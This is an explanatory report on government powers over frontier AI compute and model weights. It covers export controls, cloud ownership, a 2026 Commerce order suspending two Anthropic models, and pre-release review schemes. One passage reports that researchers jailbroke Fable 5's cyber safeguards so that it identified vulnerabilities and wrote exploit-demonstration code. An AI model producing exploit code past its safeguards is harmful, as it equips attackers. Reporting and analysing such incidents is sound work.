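# Government powers over frontier AI developers' compute and the release of model weights

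## Compute, model weights and where law can reach them

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and running time used to train and operate a model, and on the freedom to release the finished model, either as a service or as a file anyone can download. Governments have begun to use legal powers over both and are debating more. Some of these powers date from the Cold War or the railway age, and officials now extend them to AI. Legislatures wrote others specifically for AI, and many are still only proposals.

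The effect of a government power depends heavily on when in a model's development it applies. Different companies have control at different stages, and some orders come too late to work.

### From chips to weights

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is a convenient example because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering, contains a good deal about the company's suppliers. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which cites the filing.

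Sellers control who gets chips, so a state can restrict access by telling them whom not to supply. It usually does this through export controls, which are laws requiring a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. The United States applies them to AI chips bound for China. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Official Nvidia exports to China had paused after Washington tightened its controls on one chip, the H20, and Huawei had become the country's main source. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it understates what they can use. Within its own market, a state can also issue an allocation order,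 which fixes how much of a scarce good or capacity each user gets.

The chips then go into data centres. Most of the data centres used for Claude belong to cloud providers, companies that rent out computing capacity. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips for Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each with about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

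The cloud provider owns the machines and can switch them off, while the developer has only a contract. A state could impose a know-your-customer duty, requiring the provider to verify who its customers are and keep or report that information, or it could order the provider to cut a customer off. It could also impose a non-discrimination duty, requiring the provider to serve all customers, including rivals, on comparable terms. Structural separation goes further by barring one company from owning businesses at two specified levels of a supply chain, so a company with both a cloud and a model laboratory might have to sell one.

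The developer trains the model on these machines by running very large quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The usual measure of training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used. The measure appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before anybody knows what the model will be able to do. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties. At this stage the developer decides what runs, and a state could require the developer to report a training run or could forbid the run.

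Forbidding one kind of work is difficult when the same machines do several kinds. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of that went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs all its compute as one pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. An order that only cut its total capacity would leave the company to choose between its research and its paying customers.

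Training produces a set of weights, the numbers the model has learned. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes them as parameters that encode patterns from the training data and determine how the model generates its outputs. Anyone with the weights and the model's architecture can run and alter the model. The weights take months of work in a data centre to produce, but they are stored as a file that can be copied like any other. The developer controls the file, though somebody else may own the servers that store it. A state could order the developer to guard the file, hand it over for testing, or keep it from foreigners. That last order can apply inside the developer's own offices. US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

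### Two forms of release

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and sells hosted access, which means customers use the model over the internet through an app or a programming interface. Meta (with Llama) and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published open-weight models. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

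A developer can withdraw hosted access at any time. Windsurf, a startup, sold a coding tool that ran by default on a Claude model, and Anthropic cut off its access after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Ramzanali and Rajan, who want a legal duty of neutrality on model developers, cite this as a warning about private power, along with a later case in which Anthropic blocked xAI, a customer of Cursor, which was itself an Anthropic customer. The two cases are also evidence that a developer could carry out a government shut-off order, even one aimed at a single named user.

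But such an order may have to name more than the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). In a similar arrangement, OpenAI shares in the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud but has no operational control over the machines, according to Epoch AI.

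After publishing a model's weights, a developer can delete its own copy, and a court can order a website to remove another, but neither can recall the copies on other people's machines, many of them abroad. Licence terms still apply after download. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Meta has required its heavier users to sign an agreement, which a court could enforce against a company within its jurisdiction, but the model will run whether or not the user complies. Compute remains the one practical means of control after publication, since anyone running a large model needs substantial hardware. The big cloud providers host open-weight models alongside closed ones, and a government could forbid them to serve a particular model, but the ban would not stop anyone who owns enough chips to run it.

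The legal difference between hosted models and open weights is mostly one of timing. A government can let a hosted model run, wait for evidence of harm and then act. With open weights it has to act before publication, when the harm is still only predicted, and an order at that stage looks much more like a ban on publishing. US export regulations have also long excluded most software and technology that is already public.

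Hosted access does not give a developer complete control either. A customer can train another model on the hosted model's outputs to copy some of its abilities, which is called distillation, and can keep that new model after the developer closes the account.

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designed itself. The figures rely on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and they measure chips' theoretical peak speed, but these sources of error are too small to change the finding that ownership is highly concentrated. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is also located in the United States, according to an Epoch estimate reproduced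 in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). This is a large part of why American law matters so much here.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still brings the total to under half. Epoch calls these numbers more tentative than its standard work. The rest probably goes to systems that rank social media feeds and advertisements, smaller developers, and models for images or biology. A power over "AI compute" in general would therefore probably have fallen mostly on work unrelated to frontier models. The frontier developers' share may rise, however. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares that growth with a threefold yearly rise at OpenAI, and puts Anthropic's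 spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion.

Google is the clearest example of an integrated company: it designs chips, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells access to them. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta owns most of the compute it uses but has no cloud division. SpaceX, which acquired xAI and its Colossus data centres in Memphis, also seemed self-contained until 2026, when it agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini.

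Amazon and Microsoft have their own model laboratories, but they matter here mainly as cloud providers that host and fund other companies' laboratories. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. Amazon holds roughly 9% of Anthropic. Its stake cannot exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes and it has no board seat, according to Mint's *Explained*. The stake formally gives Amazon very little control, and the supply contract matters more. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also committed to minimums of $121.3 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, bringing the total to $276.2 billion, as Sean (2026) reported from the amended prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

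Anthropic and OpenAI rent their compute. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers, who are also its competitors, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Estimates of everything it has committed to pay vary widely. Forlini calculated $542 billion to $567 billion from the October prospectus, and Tom's Hardware calculated roughly $800 billion from the same document, while Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives $895.4 billion from the November amendment. Even the lowest figure is more than ten times the company's annualised revenue in mid-2026. To depend less on its rivals, Anthropic has started to lease its own data centres, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years, although partners will find the sites and run them.

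Capital spending suggests that ownership will stay concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which compiles their earnings statements. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. These figures are company-wide, and not all of the money buys AI chips. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the quarter.

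### The families of law

Governments draw these powers from five families of law. Export control works through licences, and the US Commerce Department can also send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a specified transfer now needs a licence. The June 2026 order against Anthropic is an export control measure. Emergency industrial powers, such as those in the US Defense Production Act of 1950, let a government put its own orders first or ration scarce goods on national defence grounds.

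Competition law deals with mergers and the abuse of market power. Proposals to split AI companies from their clouds draw on it and on the older law of public utilities, which aims, among other things, to prevent favouritism between similar users. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) traces that older law through railways, telephones and grain elevators. AI-specific statutes, such as the EU's AI Act, put duties directly on developers, such as testing a model, documenting it and reporting serious incidents. In voluntary agreements, companies promise things like early access for government testers. Courts will seldom enforce these promises, but a government that buys AI, grants licences and can threaten legislation has ways to penalise companies that refuse.

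The main views on what states should do lean on different parts of this law.

| View | Power it relies on | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a model by order | Export control: a licence requirement aimed at one company | Finished weights and hosted access |
| Approve releases in advance | An AI-specific statute that makes release conditional on approval | Just before release |
| Leave open release free | No power over publication; ordinary law against people who misuse a model | After release |
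| Separate compute from developers, or open it to rivals | Competition and public-utility law: structural separation, non-discrimination duties | Data centres and clouds |
| Have the state direct compute | Emergency industrial powers: allocation orders | Chips and data centres |
| Use cloud providers as checkpoints | Know-your-customer and reporting duties, orders to cut off a customer | Rented compute |

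## The case for halting a model by export-control order

The argument for a fast executive power starts from the limits of testing. A developer and its outside testers can spend months on a model and still miss a dangerous ability or a way around its safeguards, which somebody else may find a few days after launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no developer can make its safeguards perfect today, and that somebody will probably find very broad ways past them in the future.

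If a model's dangerous abilities can come to light after launch, a check before launch cannot be a government's only protection. Writing a regulation takes months, and even an urgent court case takes days or weeks. Meanwhile, users keep the dangerous ability, and a rival laboratory can go on distilling the model. A developer ordered to stop can switch off a hosted model the same afternoon. Wrongly stopping a service also does less lasting harm than wrongly leaving it running, because the service can start again, while nobody can undo an attack or recall a distilled copy. And an order against one model leaves every other launch alone, unlike a general system of approvals.

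The developer is also poorly placed to judge whether its model should be halted, because it loses money every day the model is off. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the government used one against his company, but he wanted third-party assessment first and protection against political favouritism. The two sides therefore disagree more about the power's legal basis and the evidence it requires than about whether it should exist.

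### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in its Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look harmful. A technique for getting past safeguards is called a jailbreak.

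The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's shareholder and supplier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties"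 for non-compliance. The order took effect immediately. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both off for everyone.

The shutdown was therefore total more because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest than because of the law. Export controls apply to foreign persons, which here means roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users, an American criminal could have kept access while a security researcher in London lost it. That distinction is odd if the danger is cyberattacks, which anyone can launch from anywhere, but it makes more sense if the danger is a foreign intelligence service.

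On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, having decided that safeguards were now adequate for some users. He dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) points out that Fable 5 stayed restricted, although it was the more heavily guarded of the two. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

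In return, Anthropic accepted conditions that included a promise to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, which drew on a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic's own list includes earlier and wider access for government testers, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for government research. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, although no licence requirement was left to enforce that limit.

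### Whether the order contained a danger

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled a working cyber weapon. Anthropic tested the claim by giving other models the same tasks. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, turning off Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any of these capabilities, because the other models stayed online.

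Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but the government has published no evaluation to compare with its results. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Anthropic says that researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the government's evaluation.

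The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier. By the company's own figures, it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Whether this fix required a worldwide shutdown depends on a disputed conversation. Sacks says the administration first asked Anthropic to repair the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. The company said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks both a standard process for evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies for them. An order to block one technique within a few days would have been a proportionate remedy.

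The shutdown also harmed security. For at least two weeks, the Glasswing partners lost a tool they were using to find and repair flaws, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to relent. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them.

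The government's motive for the order is also unclear. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, and the administration had some reason to worry about a model that its own developer had marketed as uniquely capable in cyber operations. But Commerce published no criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a security judgement or retaliation. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the shutdown, calls export control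 the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available.

### The statutory grounds

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter. Commerce has sent these fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, telling them they need a licence to deal with particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters are confidential and bind at once. The government can act quickly because it skips two steps at which others might object. It does not take public comment first, and Kessler told the committee that it does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

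Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Six days after the order, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, section 4817(b)(2) requires before a technology counts as emerging. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had measured every developer's models against one standard. Kessler's testimony does not really answer the procedural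 question, because he described how is-informed letters work in general and the members had asked whether Commerce skipped a procedure specific to this section.

The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules BIS administers under the Act. It allows BIS to require a licence for a specified transfer that carries an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" or a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order covered every Canadian and French user, although neither Canada nor France is one of those countries.

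The government's best defence of that breadth is the risk of diversion. An intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a third country, so a control limited to Chinese and Russian customers could be evaded. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using this section to cover every foreign person regardless of country or use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that Lutnick also did not identify the military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

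### Whether hosted access is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers of items that the regulations cover. Commerce therefore has to show that Claude is such an item and that letting somebody use it counts as exporting it.

The regulations cover "technology", which under the statute means information necessary for the development, production or use of another item. The plans for a controlled machine qualify because people need them to build it. Lutnick did not identify any item whose development, production or use requires Claude. The regulatory definition lists "models" among the forms technology can take, but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, so it was not written with anything like Claude in mind.

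The term "export" presents a greater difficulty. Ordinarily, a company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the United States. The deemed-export rule extends this to the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. BIS has read "release" narrowly. When it revised its rules in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access does not count because it does not reveal the technology. A person who types a question to Claude gets an answer, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the server. Harvard Law Review calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model.

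The treatment of ordinary software is also an argument against the order. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a machine runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. A company can therefore give a foreign employee in California the object code of a controlled program, a complete working copy, without making a deemed export, while someone who only chats with Claude receives much less than that.

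This argument works only inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an export. For users abroad, the more relevant authority is three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the view that giving customers remote access to software, without transferring technology or source code, is not an export. BIS reasoned similarly about rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's statement that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Companies across the industry have relied on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency may change its reading of its own rules, but Commerce did not respond when Reuters asked about its authority. The House had also passed a bill in January, the Remote Access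 Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Commerce could reply that distillation turns access into transfer, since a laboratory that distils Claude gains some of its abilities, much as if someone had handed it the technology. Anthropic is badly placed to dispute this, having often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do it. Harvard Law Review again draws an analogy to object code. Engineers can reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the rules do not treat handing over object code as a release of the source. The analogy is good but incomplete, because laboratories, by Anthropic's account, already distil models on a large scale. Even so, distillation takes an enormous number of queries. It could justify restricting accounts that query in bulk, but it is a weak reason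 for cutting off a single programmer in Toronto.

Rozenshtein has a different theory, which looks at individual answers and almost entirely avoids the word "release". If Claude writes something that contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks, that answer is arguably "technology" itself, and the user has plainly received it. The objection in Harvard Law Review is that Lutnick's order named two models but did not name a category of outputs or any controlled item that the outputs would help to build. Answers that nobody has yet asked for are also, at most, the kind of potential access that BIS has said is not a release.

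This argument fits the text best of those the government could make, but it supports a narrower order. Commerce could require a licence for particular kinds of output to foreign users, and Anthropic could comply by filtering out that output. A ban on all foreign use would be defensible only if the filters did not work, as Rozenshtein acknowledges, and the parties would then have had to argue about test results.

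Sanctions law would not have been easier to use. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can block "transactions", a broader term than "export", and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred use of the Act against "informational materials", which Claude's answers arguably are. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

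### Weights and published software

Model weights fit export law far better than hosted access does, because sending the file abroad transfers the model itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would restrict the developer's foreign employees, who may be needed to repair the flaw, without affecting ordinary users. Lutnick's first letter restricted Anthropic's foreign staff in this way, and he did not exempt them until two weeks later.

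The United States once wrote an export control specifically for model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes how the control was meant to work. Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally grant for 18 allied countries and territories and refuse elsewhere. Companies based in the United States or those allies did not need a licence if they stored the weights in a facility that met set security standards, but this exception excluded facilities in China, Russia and the other countries on the American arms-embargo list. BIS also claimed authority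 over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips, though Gibson Dunn doubted it could enforce this.

The rule exempted open models, whose weights a developer had "published" within the meaning of section 734.7 of the regulations, and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. The second exemption would have automatically covered more closed models with each stronger open release. It is sensible enough, as there is little point in licensing the export of a model when a better one is free to download.

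Section 734.7, the general exclusion for published software, is much older than the AI rule and exists partly out of respect for free speech. It has the strange effect that a company may need a licence to send closely guarded weights to its own office abroad, but needs none to post equally powerful weights for the whole world. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that published weights are exempt because nobody can practically contain them after publication. An is-informed letter meant to halt an open model would therefore have to arrive before publication, which raises constitutional problems that a later section discusses.

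Harvard Law Review suggests that section 734.7 might also have protected Anthropic, because so many people were using Fable 5. This is in tension with Anthropic's better argument, which is that using Claude over the internet transfers no software to the user. If that is right, hundreds of millions of users have received no software, and it is hard to see how Anthropic has published any.

The Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but it would not have served his purpose, because it covered possession of the weights and not use of the model. BIS, part of his department, had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. It formally rescinded the rule in an interim final rule on remote access to AI chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) confirms.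 In the new rule BIS states that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Some commentators on the June order date the rescission too early. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review that BIS did so in May 2025.

### The lawsuit and later use

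Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators and has Canadian developers who work from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its outputs were informational materials, and described its loss of Fable 5 as "immediate, irreparable and existential". Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he was suing because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

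*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case within days of the order's withdrawal. No court ruled on any of the arguments above. The order lasted 18 days, less time than most courts need to decide a contested point of statutory law, and a developer with a prospectus to file and a product to restore has strong reasons to settle. Commerce could easily issue several such orders without a judge deciding whether it has the power to do so.

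The government may not need to use this power often. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the voluntary testing arrangements in the president's executive order of 2 June. No second letter halting a model appears to have become public by early December 2026, but is-informed letters are confidential and a company that received one might prefer not to disclose it.

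BIS has meanwhile given itself another is-informed power, over chips. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that section 744.24, part of the November rule, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specified chips because they may end up in data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. This time BIS published the rule, with a numerical threshold and a 60-day comment period. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something similar for models by publishing a control in 0Y521, a holding category in its classification system, once officials have worked out which technical features worry them. Developers would then know before launch what would make a model subject to the control.

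## The case for government approval before release

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce publish the criteria for bringing a model under control before anyone launches it. A more ambitious version would have a government test every highly capable model before release and allow the launch only if the model passes. Supporters think this is safer than an emergency order because outsiders would not yet have the model and so could not use it in an attack or distil it while officials decided.

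Supporters also think approval before release is fairer. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 three days after it launched. Under a standing test, a developer would learn of a flaw while it could still fix it quietly and before any customer depended on the model, and its rivals would face the same standard. A refusal would also leave test results for a court to examine, whereas Commerce has never published the evaluation behind its June order.

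The idea had support inside the Trump administration. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The article favours binding review but concedes that the comparison with drugs is loose. A drug is a fixed compound, while a model's behaviour depends on how people fine-tune it, prompt it and connect it to other systems. The article therefore bases its case on cybersecurity, where a tester can establish fairly objectively whether a model has exploited a vulnerability.

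Both sides in the Fable 5 dispute accepted that the model had found vulnerabilities, which suggests that establishing this ability settles only part of the question. A regulator would also have to judge how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, and how long its safeguards will hold once thousands of people try to break them. Those judgments are much less objective than a test of whether an exploit runs. A benchmark can identify models that need closer review, but someone still has to set the pass mark.

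### The American arrangement

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce acted against Anthropic. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. According to media reports described in the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), David Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, persuaded Trump to hold that draft back. Sacks dropped his opposition when officials cut the limit to 30 days.

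The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things. One is a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber abilities. The NSA's director uses it, after consulting other officials, to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework, which works as follows:

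1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences before everyone else gets it.

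The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually comes later, so the whole wait can be longer than a month. The benchmark is also secret, unlike the known test that supporters of approval have in mind, though officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". There are decent reasons for secrecy, since a published test of hacking ability would be easy to train for and might itself expose vulnerabilities. But a developer cannot check in advance whether its model will be covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats companies alike.

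The order has no rule for a disagreement on day 30. The Brennan Center also doubts that the agencies can do the work, because CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury knows more about banks' security problems than about AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations. An approval system with too few testers would either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones.

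Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model, which lets the administration call the whole process voluntary. Hayes and colleagues go too far in reading the clause as barring the government from making the review compulsory, because it establishes only that section 3 does not create that power. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, including export control, and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was at odds with the spirit of the order, but Anthropic could not have sued to enforce section 3(c).

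OpenAI was the next company to deal with the government over a launch, before the framework existed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government, and said that officials had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats that report as the point when government approval became a formal practice.

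Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms. The framework also explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Leaving out open models is backwards on safety grounds, because they cannot be recalled once published and so review before release matters most for them.

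One explanation is that a voluntary scheme was never going to reach Moonshot or Alibaba, the Chinese companies behind several of the strongest open models. Another, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave to Axios, is that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than it fears Chinese competition. Neither explains why the government could not have invited American developers of open models to submit their models before publication.

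On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) counts the accord as support for his proposal that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It concerns how companies supervise themselves and does not add a government decision before a model's release.

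### Voluntary or compulsory

The White House presents the June order as work done "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), and contrasts it with what it regards as the Biden administration's top-down approach. The order as written fits that description. Hayes and colleagues observe that it has no penalty for developers that don't take part and no power to delay or block a release. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the House's AI caucus, accepted the order's terms as written in June and criticised it for how much it still allowed companies to release.

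Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the government has built a licensing system anyway. He says no single step amounts to licensing, but together they do. Commerce shut down one company's models, and two weeks later that company's main rival held back a launch at officials' request. He made the case again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), noting that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

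Conner relies on only two events, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer. Better evidence comes from two officials who have described export controls as the penalty for staying out of the voluntary testing scheme, which has no penalties of its own. Kessler did so in his July warning to developers who ignored the testing arrangements. More recently Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, reportedly said that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The Cato Institute quotes only that word of the threat directly, so it is hard to know how firmly he put it.

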